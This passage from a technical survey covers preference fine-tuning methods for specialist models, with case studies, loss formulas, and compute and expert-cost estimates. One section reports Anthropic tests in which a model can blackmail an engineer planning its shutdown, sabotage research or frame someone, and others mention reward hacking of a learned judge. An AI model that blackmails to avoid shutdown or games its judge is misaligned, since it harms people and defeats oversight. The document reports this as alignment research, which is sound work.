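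He also mixed in ordinary preference pairs. Some contained two argument maps of the same text, and the map by a 70-billion-weight model was preferred to the one by an 8-billion-weight model. Geng and colleagues had used the same shortcut. The texts ranged from drug reviews to court decisions. The other pairs came from Tülu 3 and were meant to preserve the model's general skills.

Training ran for 12 iterations, switching between detailed analysis and argument maps every three iterations so that the model would return to old problems with new skills. In each iteration, the latest model wrote five candidate lines for each of about 4,000 problems. If four of the five matched the demonstration exactly, the problem had only a one-in-five chance of staying in the training set. This filter is useful for single lines, which can easily match word for word, but it misses different lines that are just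 as good.

The program then trained on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss, using batches of 64 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$. Each iteration took about half an hour on two H100 processors, plus a few minutes to write the candidates. The whole run needed a little over 12 processor-hours, or about $25.

The last three rows of the table show how many points written reasoning added to accuracy. The LSAT is the American law school admission test.

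| Test | Original Llama | After SFT | After SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid Argdown at the first attempt | 80.8 | 98.9 | 79.5 |
| Map with the same structure as the reference | 1.3 | 44.0 | 17.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 54.7 | 48.2 | 49.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Gain from reasoning, LogiQA2 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Gain from reasoning, LSAT logic | 20.8 | 3.9 | 12.9 |
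| Gain from reasoning, LSAT reading | 27.5 | 13.8 | 21.2 |

This phase restored over half of the lost benefit from reasoning on these three tests and a little of the general ability, but the model lost much of its new skill. A fifth of its first attempts contained invalid Argdown, slightly more than for the original Llama, although Betz judges that the model has mastered the notation overall. The map test favours the SFT model because its questions come from the same synthetic collection as a quarter of the SFT data. Some of the fall in matching maps may therefore mean only that the new model draws its maps differently, but that can't explain the invalid syntax.

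It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from self-play. The Tülu 3 pairs could have restored the reasoning by themselves, and Betz reports no run without them. In conversation, he found the model more flexible than before, but it still made basic mistakes. When he asked for an argument with a single premise, the model gave a premise that nearly restated the conclusion.

### Checking arguments by program

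In *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), Betz trained the SPIN model further with online DPO, using about 40 automatic checks instead of a judge. One check tests whether the Argdown is valid. Another tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, after the model has translated them into logical symbols.

At the start the model failed some tasks on every attempt, so there were no correct answers to use as the preferred ones. Betz's method, called HIRPO, rewrites the instruction to suit the answers. In his example, suppose the model is asked what 8 times 7 is and answers 56 and 65. One pair uses the plain question and prefers 56. In another pair, the instruction is to mix up the digits and 65 is preferred, which shows the model what was wrong with that answer. If the model answers only 65 and "Yes", HIRPO changes the instruction to avoid answers that aren't numbers, and 65 is preferred.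 When every attempt at a task fails, the model also turns the error messages into feedback and writes a revision, which gives further pairs.

At first, the model could not set out informal or logical arguments. It learned to set out informal ones after about four rounds and logical ones after about 20, but it never learned to produce a logical analysis together with matching annotations in the source text. Better test results also did not lead directly to better conversations. For example, when Betz asked the model to map the argument in a text about school uniforms, it replied that the text contained no argument.

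Betz was aware that a model might pass such checks without analysing anything well. A model could do this easily by adding the premise that the conclusion is true whenever the other premises are, which makes any argument valid. Betz's example of a logical analysis, about money in elections, contains a premise very close to this. Some of his additional quality scores test whether the premises fit the source text, but no program can settle whether the text's author had an added premise in mind.

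Betz also co-wrote *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that automatically analyses arbitrary arguments and used it to produce a training set, Arguinas. They found that models trained to reconstruct arguments did better on seven critical-thinking tasks than models without this training, and that training on Arguinas helped most. Learning to analyse arguments weakened the model's reasoning in Betz's first phase, but these results show that it needn't.

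### StoicLLM: 300 passages from Seneca and Epictetus

Stoicism is an ancient philosophy that treats virtue as the only true good. Few of its texts survive, which limits how many demonstrations a developer can collect. In *StoicLLM*, Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026) tested how much two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, could learn from 300 examples.

Khan and colleagues scanned translations of Seneca's letters and Epictetus's works, had a model transcribe the pages, and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to repair spacing and punctuation without changing the words. For each passage, Claude then wrote a question that the passage could answer. The researchers used the passage as the chosen answer and the small models' own responses to the question as the rejected answers. These pairs resemble those in the first iteration of SPIN.

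The losses differ from SPIN's and DPO's because neither uses a reference model. Both start from $p(y)$, the typical probability of a token in answer $y$, which is the whole answer's probability raised to the power of one over its length. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\eta\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\qquad\text{with}\quad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

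Here η sets the weight of the comparison. Suppose a passage from Seneca has a typical token probability of 0.5 and the model's own answer has 0.8. Their odds are 1 and 4, so the comparison loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. DPO's loss would start at 0.69 for this pair, as for every other pair, whereas ORPO's loss depends from the start on how much more likely the model's own answer is.

AlphaPO has no SFT term in its basic loss. It gives each answer a score and asks for a lead of at least γ:

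$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AlphaPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\gamma\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad s(y)=-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,p(y)^{-\alpha}$$

The constant α changes how the score grows with $p$. As α approaches zero, the difference in scores becomes β times the difference in average log-probability, as in SimPO. Doubling $p$ then always adds the same amount, 0.69 at β = 1. At α = 1 with the same β, doubling $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 5, but doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds only 1.25. A larger α therefore puts more weight on making unlikely answers more likely.

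Each run used three epochs and a batch size of eight, so training on the largest dataset took about 112 weight updates. Khan and colleagues used one Nvidia H200 processor and a variant of LoRA.

To grade the results, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 100 questions about modern life and draft a rubric from an encyclopedia article on Stoicism. They then edited the rubric, which has six criteria for philosophical content and two for style, each worth 1 to 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 each graded every answer three times. Their average scores were 20, 29 and 25 out of 40 respectively, but they mostly agreed on which answers were better. Averaging the three models' scores keeps one lenient model from dominating the results, but it can't remove a preference that all three share. No expert on Stoicism graded the answers.

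Every model was instructed to be a Stoic philosopher. The last row gives results for untrained models that also had a few examples in the prompt.

| Training | Qwen3 4B, ORPO | Qwen3 4B, AlphaPO | Llama 3.2 3B, ORPO | Llama 3.2 3B, AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 27.8 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 100 examples | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| 200 examples | 28.4 | 29.3 | 21.5 | 19.8 |
| 300 examples | 29.0 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 21.6 |
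| None, examples in the prompt | 32.2 | 32.2 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

The best trained Qwen model achieved 70% of the gain from putting examples in the prompt, and the best trained Llama model achieved 88%. Prompting with examples was therefore both cheaper and better for each model, although training leaves the prompt free for other text. The choice of base model also mattered more than training, since untrained Qwen beat every version of Llama.

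Khan and colleagues suggest that AlphaPO needs a capable base model, whereas ORPO's penalty on rejected answers guides a weaker one. ORPO's SFT term may also help, because it directly teaches a way of writing that Llama rarely produced on its own. They didn't test the penalty and the SFT term separately.

### Why the models didn't learn duties to others

The Stoics also taught that people owe justice and fellowship to all of humanity. On this criterion, no model averaged more than 2.2 out of 5. Untrained Qwen scored 1.8 with or without examples in the prompt, and training with AlphaPO on 300 examples raised its score to 2.2. Llama scored 1.4 before and after training with ORPO. By contrast, the trained Qwen models scored above 4.5 for governing one's own judgments.

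Since examples in the prompt didn't help either, Khan and colleagues conclude that small models saw too little about such duties in pre-training. The test can't establish this. One of its questions asks how to limit screen time without feeling left out, and a good Stoic could answer it without mentioning humanity. The rubric would still give that answer 1 out of 5, because it scores a missing theme the same as a contradicted one. Scoring real passages from Seneca, or a much larger model's answers, would show whether the small models or the questions are responsible for the low scores.

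The training data may have contributed too. Khan and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 passages concern duties to others, and they left out Marcus Aurelius, who writes about these duties repeatedly. A developer with so few examples needs to count how many cover each topic.

The published answers also show that a model's style can improve even if its knowledge does not. After ORPO training on 300 examples, Llama answered the question about screen time with a quotation it attributed to Lucretius that includes "You are not living, you are merely existing." The quotation is almost certainly invented, and Lucretius was an Epicurean, not a Stoic.

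### Training a judge on expert ratings

All of StoicLLM's grades depended on general-purpose models. A project at Redwood Research and Anthropic instead collected ratings from people who work on such questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that experts who can't agree on whether a moral theory is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

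The 2025 version of their dataset, LMCA, has 951 critiques of 442 short texts about ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. Experts rated each critique for qualities such as clarity, correctness, and whether it attacks a central point, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

The argument in one text is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05, since it is a fact that someone holds a moral belief, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise is not purely factual, because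 calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs. The experts rated this critique at least 0.95.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 experiment, used these ratings to train Qwen 3.6 27B with LoRA. The model takes a text and a critique and outputs a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. The loss trains the model to produce a bell-shaped spread of probability around the expert's rating. If training only matched the average, the model could reach a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. This is supervised training, and it needs neither preference pairs nor expert reasoning.

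The error measure compares critiques of the same text two at a time. Each pair that the judge puts in the wrong order adds the difference between the experts' ratings, pairs in the right order add nothing, and the total is divided by the number of pairs. If the experts rate three critiques 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the judge swaps the best two, the error is 0.4 divided by three, or about 0.13.

The team repeated the experiment on five train-test splits of the data, and training reduced the error in all five. Training closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote out its reasoning and rated each critique three times. The table shows one of the five splits in detail.

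| Training | Critiques | English error | Mandarin error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 epochs | 343 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 epochs | 262 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer run halved the error, even though it used fewer critiques because the team had set some aside to monitor training. It is a single run, but it suggests that the main experiments stopped too early.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially those written by models. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that experts rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained judge scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, and the trained judge scored none that high. For human-written critiques rated equally low, the share fell from 10% to zero.

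This pattern suggests the judge may have learned to recognise who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues had warned that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could do well by marking down anything that sounds like a model. The team tested the judge on rewritten critiques and on translations into Mandarin. The improvement persisted on the rewritten critiques. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions, though the 12-epoch run performed almost as well in Mandarin as in English.

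These tests make it unlikely that the judge relies on exact wording, but they don't rule out cues that survive a paraphrase, such as how many points a critique makes or what kind of objection it raises. Rewriting had barely changed the untrained judge's ratings either, so the rewritten critiques probably kept whatever had led that judge to overrate bad ones.

### From a judge to preference labels

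A judge like this could supply the labels for DPO. The model in training would write several critiques of a text, the judge would score them, and a program would pair the highest-scoring critique with the lowest. If each rating takes 5 to 15 minutes, the 343 ratings behind the judge represent roughly 30 to 90 hours of expert work, while rating both answers in 6,000 pairs by hand would take 1,000 to 3,000 hours. A developer could keep only the pairs with a wide gap in score, since the judge is less likely to have ordered those wrongly.

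Training may not be necessary. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a model the rubric and three rated critiques of a text, then asking it to rate a new critique, and reports that the resulting ratings are fairly accurate. By then the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. Because experts' ratings vary, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100 for agreement with the experts.

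*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* leaves this use of the judge to future work, and its team expects reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's weaknesses, to be a major problem. One round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model less opportunity to find such weaknesses than online training does, but it would still reinforce any error the judge makes consistently. New expert ratings of the trained model's critiques, especially those the judge scores highest, would show whether that had happened.

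### Teaching Claude Why: from advice to conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model did when it had a chance to act badly, whereas StoicLLM's tests measured what a model wrote about virtue. Anthropic's tests give a model a fictional job with a goal, tools, and an unethical way to reach the goal. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him or her. Others offer chances to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of these tests on average.

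The main experiments used SFT, with no preference pairs or self-play. Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant declines to do the wrong thing. They also tried versions in which the assistant discusses its ethical reasons, which they produced by adding an instruction about values when generating the answers and removing it before training. In a third dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

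| SFT data | Tokens | Bad conduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the published example of advice, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be able to shut off without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why operators and regulators should take part in the decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. If this example is typical in length, 3 million tokens amounts to between 2,000 and 3,000 conversations.

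Training on the advice changed what the model did when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself, even though the advice contained no tools and never put the assistant in a dilemma. The model trained on it also did better in a broader automated assessment of misconduct than the models trained on scenarios like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

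Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only demonstrating the action. After Claude drafted each piece of advice, another copy rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. This step seems to have been especially important, because in their tests the rate of bad conduct without it was 19%, little better than with no training.

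So the ethical advice had to be very good, and a developer in another field would need an equally clear standard for revising answers. The revision also complicates the comparison with the 85-million-token set. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe revising that set's answers in the same way, so some of the 28-fold reduction in data may come from better answers rather than the choice of subject.

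Choosing good examples automatically was also difficult. When the team filtered the scenarios with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, the results were worse than when they simply checked that the assistant had behaved well. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of conduct in such situations. Anyone who labels pairs with a general-purpose judge model runs the same risk in fields that its training didn't cover well.

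The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, using the same method as pre-training. In a separate experiment, a large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This took far more text than the advice did. Blackmail was still declining as the document collection grew to more than 300 million tokens.

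When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers, the models recalled the constitution less accurately and invented more of its contents. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas conversations mainly teach them to use what they have already learned. If the same holds in other fields, a developer whose model lacks knowledge should train it on the field's texts before using demonstrations or preference pairs to shape its answers.

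## Data and compute for a domain-specific model

A developer planning a new model has to decide how many examples to collect, who will judge them and how much compute to rent. The table lists what earlier projects used. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Project | Starting model | Examples | Source of answers or labels | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | Mistral 7B after SFT | 62,000 pairs | GPT-4 | 32–64 A100-hours | MT-Bench from 6.64 to 7.34 |
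| SPIN | Zephyr SFT model, 7B | 50,000 demonstrations | ChatGPT | 288 A100-hours | Average of six tests from 58.1 to 63.2 |
| T-SPIN | Mistral 7B | 50,000 demonstrations | ChatGPT | – | Average of ten tests 45.0; SFT on 200,000 gave 44.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 32B model after SFT | 200,000 pairs | Size of the model that answered | Up to 1,152 H100-hours | AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7 |
| Financial reasoning, DPO | Qwen3-4B after SFT | 19,450 pairs from 6,251 questions | Reference answers | – | Accuracy from 75.0% to 78.6% |
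| OffSeeker, DPO | Qwen3-8B after SFT | 21,000 pairs | A language model | – | GAIA from 47.6 to 51.5 |
| Who should answer a patient, DPO | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 1,300 messages | One physician | One A100 | F1 from 0.58 to 0.74 |
| Argunauts, SPIN phase | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | Over 5,000 lines, plus synthetic data | Mainly one philosopher's analyses | 12 H100-hours | Gain from reasoning on LogiQA2 from 0.8 to 9.2 points |
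| StoicLLM, AlphaPO | Qwen3 4B | 300 passages | Seneca and Epictetus | One H200 | 27.8 to 30.9 out of 40; examples in the prompt gave 32.2 |
| RARO, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 103,000 answers | The dataset's final answers | 32 H100s | 57.5%; SFT gave 42.3% |
| R-AIRL, medicine | Qwen2.5 7B | 7,000 questions with reasoning | The dataset's traces | One A100-class processor | 67.1%; SFT gave 65.4% |
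| Ethical advice, SFT | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 million tokens | Claude, following its constitution | – | Misconduct from 22% to about 1% |

The two scores in each row can be compared with each other, but gains cannot be compared across rows because the tests and their scales differ. The processor-hours for Zephyr and SPIN are roughly comparable, since both teams trained all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model on the same type of processor. StoicLLM is the only project in the table with a result for worked examples in the prompt.

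The example counts need the most careful interpretation. SPIN's starting model had already trained on 200,000 demonstrations, and Betz's 5,000 lines came largely from fewer than 1,000 analyses. For budgeting, the useful figure is the number of separate pieces of work an expert had to do.

General datasets are large partly because they cover many tasks. In the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues sorted by task, requests for information made up 37–51% of the prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up 2–6% each. A 2–6% share of TuluDPO's roughly 271,000 pairs would be 5,000 to 16,000 pairs per task, similar to what the specialist projects used.

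### Memory and LoRA

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With the usual optimiser, Adam, and weights stored mainly at 16-bit precision, training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. An 8-billion-weight model therefore needs 128 GB, and DPO's reference model adds 16 GB.

| What the processors must hold | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 16 GB, nearly all frozen |
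| Gradients, 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 0.1 GB |
| A more precise copy of the trained weights, 4 bytes each | 32 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 8 bytes per weight | 64 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Reference model | 16 GB | none |
| Total | 144 GB | about 17 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so full training needs at least two before counting the intermediate results stored during training, which grow with the length of the text. For a 10,000-token answer, the scores for all 128,000 vocabulary tokens at every position alone take about 5 GB, unless the program calculates the scores in pieces.

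LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves memory by leaving the original weights alone. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix $W$, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,096 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Adding such pairs throughout Llama 3 8B gives about 42 million trainable weights, which are the only ones that need gradients and optimiser data.

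The frozen model can also serve as DPO's reference model. $B$ starts at zero, so the policy and the reference model are identical at first. During training, the program gets the reference probabilities by running the model without $BA$, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

Switching off the LoRA weights gives the reference model only if the frozen weights $W$ are those of the intended reference model. A developer who also used LoRA for SFT has to add the SFT stage's $BA$ permanently to $W$ before starting DPO. Otherwise, switching off the DPO stage's LoRA weights gives the model from before SFT. SPIN needs the same step after every iteration, because its reference model is the latest version.

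### Counting operations

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about four more. DPO also runs the reference model, which adds another two, so the total is about eight operations per weight per token.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs and each answer, with its prompt, has 1,000 tokens. The program processes both answers in each pair, or 20 million tokens, so one pass with an 8-billion-weight model takes

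$$8\times(8\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{7})\approx1.3\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

At $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, this takes 53 minutes of processor time. LoRA reduces it to about 40 minutes because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. One pass of SFT on 10,000 demonstrations takes 20 minutes when all the weights are trained.

In SPIN, the model has to generate answers as well as train on them. Generating 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens takes only $1.6\times10^{17}$ operations, an eighth as many as training. But the model generates one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all 16 GB of weights from memory, which an H100 can do only about 200 times a second. Generating many answers at once lets them share each read, but generation still uses much less of the processor's speed than training does. If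 generation runs at a tenth of the training speed, it takes 1.1 hours per round, and three rounds of SPIN with one training pass each take six hours.

Reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens multiply the number of tokens by ten. They also add about 16% to the operations per token, because the model compares every token with all those before it. The estimates are then:

| Run with 10,000 examples | Operations | Hours on one H100 |
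|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,000-token answers | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9 |
| SPIN, three rounds, 1,000-token answers | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 |
| DPO, 10,000-token traces | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| SPIN, three rounds, 10,000-token traces | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ | 70 |

The DPO rows apply when the preference pairs already exist. If the model has to write five answers to each prompt so that a judge can pick the best and worst, generating 50,000 ordinary answers takes another 5.6 hours. DPO then takes about as much compute as three rounds of SPIN.

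Real runs are slower than these estimates. The next table applies the same arithmetic to models with seven billion weights, again assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and 40% of the processor's rated speed for training. The actual answers may have been longer or shorter.

| Run | Measured processor-hours | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO on 62,000 pairs for one to three epochs, A100 | 32–64 | 15–46 |
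| SPIN, training in the first iteration, A100 | 35 | 25 |
| SPACE, training in one iteration, H100 | 26 | 4 per epoch |
| SPACE, writing 50,000 answers, H100 | 7 | 5 |

The A100 runs by Tunstall and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues took between 1.4 and about two times as long as estimated. SPACE's training took over three times its estimate, even assuming two epochs per iteration. A developer can allow for such overruns by multiplying the estimates by five.

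The arithmetic is better at predicting ratios. A DPO pair should take 2.7 times as much compute as an SFT example, or three times as much with LoRA, because it has two answers and needs a reference model. In Savage and colleagues' clinical timings, DPO took 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as SFT.

### What processors and experts cost

Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of completed rentals from specialist cloud companies in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. Large cloud companies can charge more. Amazon's price for capacity booked in advance was $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

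The $2 an hour assumed for Olmo 3 is therefore out of date, and the H100 costs calculated from it would now be about 37% higher. Rental prices had been rising for a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Experts' pay varies far more, by profession and country. The following table assumes that an expert is paid $100 an hour and needs 10 minutes to judge a pair and 30 minutes to write a demonstration. The judging time is within the 5 to 15 minutes that one rating took in Cooper and colleagues' project. The computing columns use the estimates for 1,000-token answers and the $2.74 price.

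| Examples | Experts judge pairs | Experts write demonstrations | Computing for DPO, one epoch | Computing for SPIN, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $8,300 | $25,000 | $0.12 | $0.82 |
| 5,000 | $83,000 | $250,000 | $1.20 | $8 |
| 50,000 | $830,000 | $2.5 million | $12 | $82 |

The experts' time accounts for most of the cost at all three sizes. Even if training takes five times as long as estimated and the developer needs 20 runs to find good settings, SPIN on 5,000 demonstrations costs $820, or 0.3% of what the experts cost. Computing would cost more than the experts only if they earned less than 33 cents an hour, so the conclusion hardly depends on the assumed wage.

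At 50,000 examples, the main obstacle is finding enough experts. Judging that many pairs would take one expert 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and writing that many demonstrations would take about 14 years. None of the projects in the table at the start of this section had experts write or judge anywhere near that many examples for the purpose.

Computing costs start to matter when a program or another model supplies the labels. Scoring the answers to Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt. At that rate, 5,000 prompts would cost $185, compared with about $120 for twenty slow runs of DPO on 5,000 pairs. Labelling with a commercial model has probably become cheaper since then. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that AI token prices fell sharply during 2026 while processor rents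 rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Methods that train a critic cost much more to run. At the October price, every 300 steps of RARO on DeepMath would cost about $1,200, even with a model of only 1.5 billion weights. This computing cost can become the largest expense for a hospital or law firm that already has the experts' answers on file.

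### OpenAI's advice and the end of its fine-tuning service

In June 2025 OpenAI offered DPO as a service and published a guide for its customers, *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025). The guide recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers first, then DPO on the resulting model. According to the guide, a model that already favours the right kind of answer needs smaller changes during DPO, which makes training more stable.

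According to the guide, the right number of pairs depends on the task, but more is generally better, and it gives a range of "thousands to tens of thousands". The UltraFeedback results in chat are consistent with this, although Savage and colleagues' work with 1,300 patient messages suggests that a narrower task may need fewer.

The guide's worked example is much smaller. A fictional company wants its customer-service model to sound enthusiastic, so GPT-4.1 mini writes a friendly and a blunt answer to each of 500 questions. The program trains on 400 of these pairs for two epochs, with 50 for monitoring and 50 for testing. OpenAI presents the data only as an illustration, and since a prompt alone produced the friendly answers, the company could have used that prompt instead of training. The guide suggests starting with β around 1, but the example uses 0.1.

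OpenAI recommends DPO for tone, style and other matters of judgement, and reinforcement learning for complex tasks with measurable results. It advises against using DPO to teach completely new tasks or SFT to add entirely new knowledge, for which it suggests retrieval. The successes with financial questions and web research show that DPO can also help where answers are right or wrong, if the model already succeeds some of the time.

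OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is withdrawing. On 7 May 2026 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. From 2 July it accepted new jobs only from organisations that had run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs. OpenAI's platform for testing models, which the guide uses to grade answers, was due to close on 30 November 2026.

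Existing customers can run their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a model from April 2025, the retirement date was 23 October 2026. A developer who wants a specialist model to last longer needs one with downloadable weights. SPIN also requires downloadable weights, unless a provider offers a way to update the reference model between rounds.

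### Choosing a method for a new field

**1. Prompting.** The developer tries a strong current model with a careful prompt and retrieval, and has an expert read the answers to a few dozen real questions. If the answers are good enough, training is unnecessary. This is more likely now than when most of the experiments took place. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that OpenAI gave newer models' ability as its reason for closing the service. Training may still be worthwhile if the data must stay on the premises, or if a small model has to do the work cheaply.

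DPO is unlikely to supply facts that the model lacks. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests, TuluDPO raised a Llama model's score on competition mathematics from 12.1 to 22.7 and on following exact instructions from 72.5 to 80.4, but on the MMLU knowledge test only from 62.3 to 63.5. The remedy for missing facts is better retrieval or further training on the field's texts. If the model has the facts but reasons, judges or writes badly, the developer can go on to the next step.

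**2. Evaluation data.** The evaluation questions have to be set aside before anyone writes training examples, so that none of them gets into the training data. About 200 real questions, spread over the field's main topics, are enough to detect a large improvement. In 200 blind comparisons between two models, a result of 50% has a margin of error of seven points, so a new model that wins 54% may be no better than the old one. Distinguishing 54% from 50% takes about 600 comparisons.

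Two experts should also independently judge the same 50 pairs of answers. If they agree little more often than chance, the field has no shared standard for a model to learn, and the experts need to write clearer criteria first.

**3. Collect demonstrations.** Experts write a few hundred demonstrations, and the developer uses SFT to train one model on half of them and a second on all of them. If the second model is clearly better, more demonstrations are worth buying. If the two are about equal but both still make mistakes, the developer should try another method. If a fine-tuned model does worse than the original model with a good prompt, the developer should check the demonstrations for flaws before doing anything else.

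**4. Choosing between SPIN, DPO and a learned critic.** The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of about 100 questions that have demonstrations. An expert compares the answers and demonstrations without knowing who wrote which.

| What the expert finds | What to try |
|---|---|
| The demonstration is nearly always better | One round of SPIN |
| The model's answers to the same question vary from good to bad | DPO on those answers |
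| Every answer fails, usually in the same way | More demonstrations, or DPO with corrected answers as the chosen ones |
| The conclusions are wrong, and the experts recorded only conclusions | Reinforcement learning with a verifier, or else a learned critic |

When the top row applies, SPIN is the natural first choice. By the estimates above, one round on 500 demonstrations takes about six minutes of processor time. No experiment has established how many of the model's answers can be as good as the demonstrations before SPIN's training suffers. The expert should also check that the demonstrations are better than the model's answers in substance, not just different in length and style.

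For DPO, labels cost almost nothing if a program can compare an attempt with a reference answer, as in the financial project. Otherwise, the developer can test a judge model on 100 pairs that experts have labelled. If the judge agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other, it can label the rest. If it doesn't, the experts have to label them, starting with about 1,000 pairs chosen at random.

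A learned critic is the last resort because it is expensive and there is little evidence that it works with small datasets. RARO's experiments all used at least 40,000 expert answers, and R-AIRL used far fewer only where a program could check answers by matching. Before training a critic, a developer can test an untrained one on 100 pairs, each with an expert's answer and a wrong answer from the model. If the critic picks the expert's answer no more often than chance, or only because of its style, training with it is unlikely to improve the model's reasoning.

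**5. Testing again after one round.** The developer should compare the new model with the SFT model on the evaluation questions, and do the same for a control that had the same amount of extra SFT. General tests are useful too, because DPO sharply reduced the share of safe answers in one experiment and the share of correct diagnoses in another. If the new model doesn't do better by more than the margin of error, the developer should keep the SFT model.

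Testing a model costs far more than training it. At 10 minutes each, 200 comparisons take 33 hours and cost $3,300, while the round of SPIN being tested costs less than a dollar. A project with 500 demonstrations, 1,000 pairs judged by experts and three such tests would need about 520 hours of expert work, or $52,000. Computing for 20 slow runs each of SPIN and DPO would add less than $100. If a judge model could label the pairs reliably, the total would fall to about $35,000.
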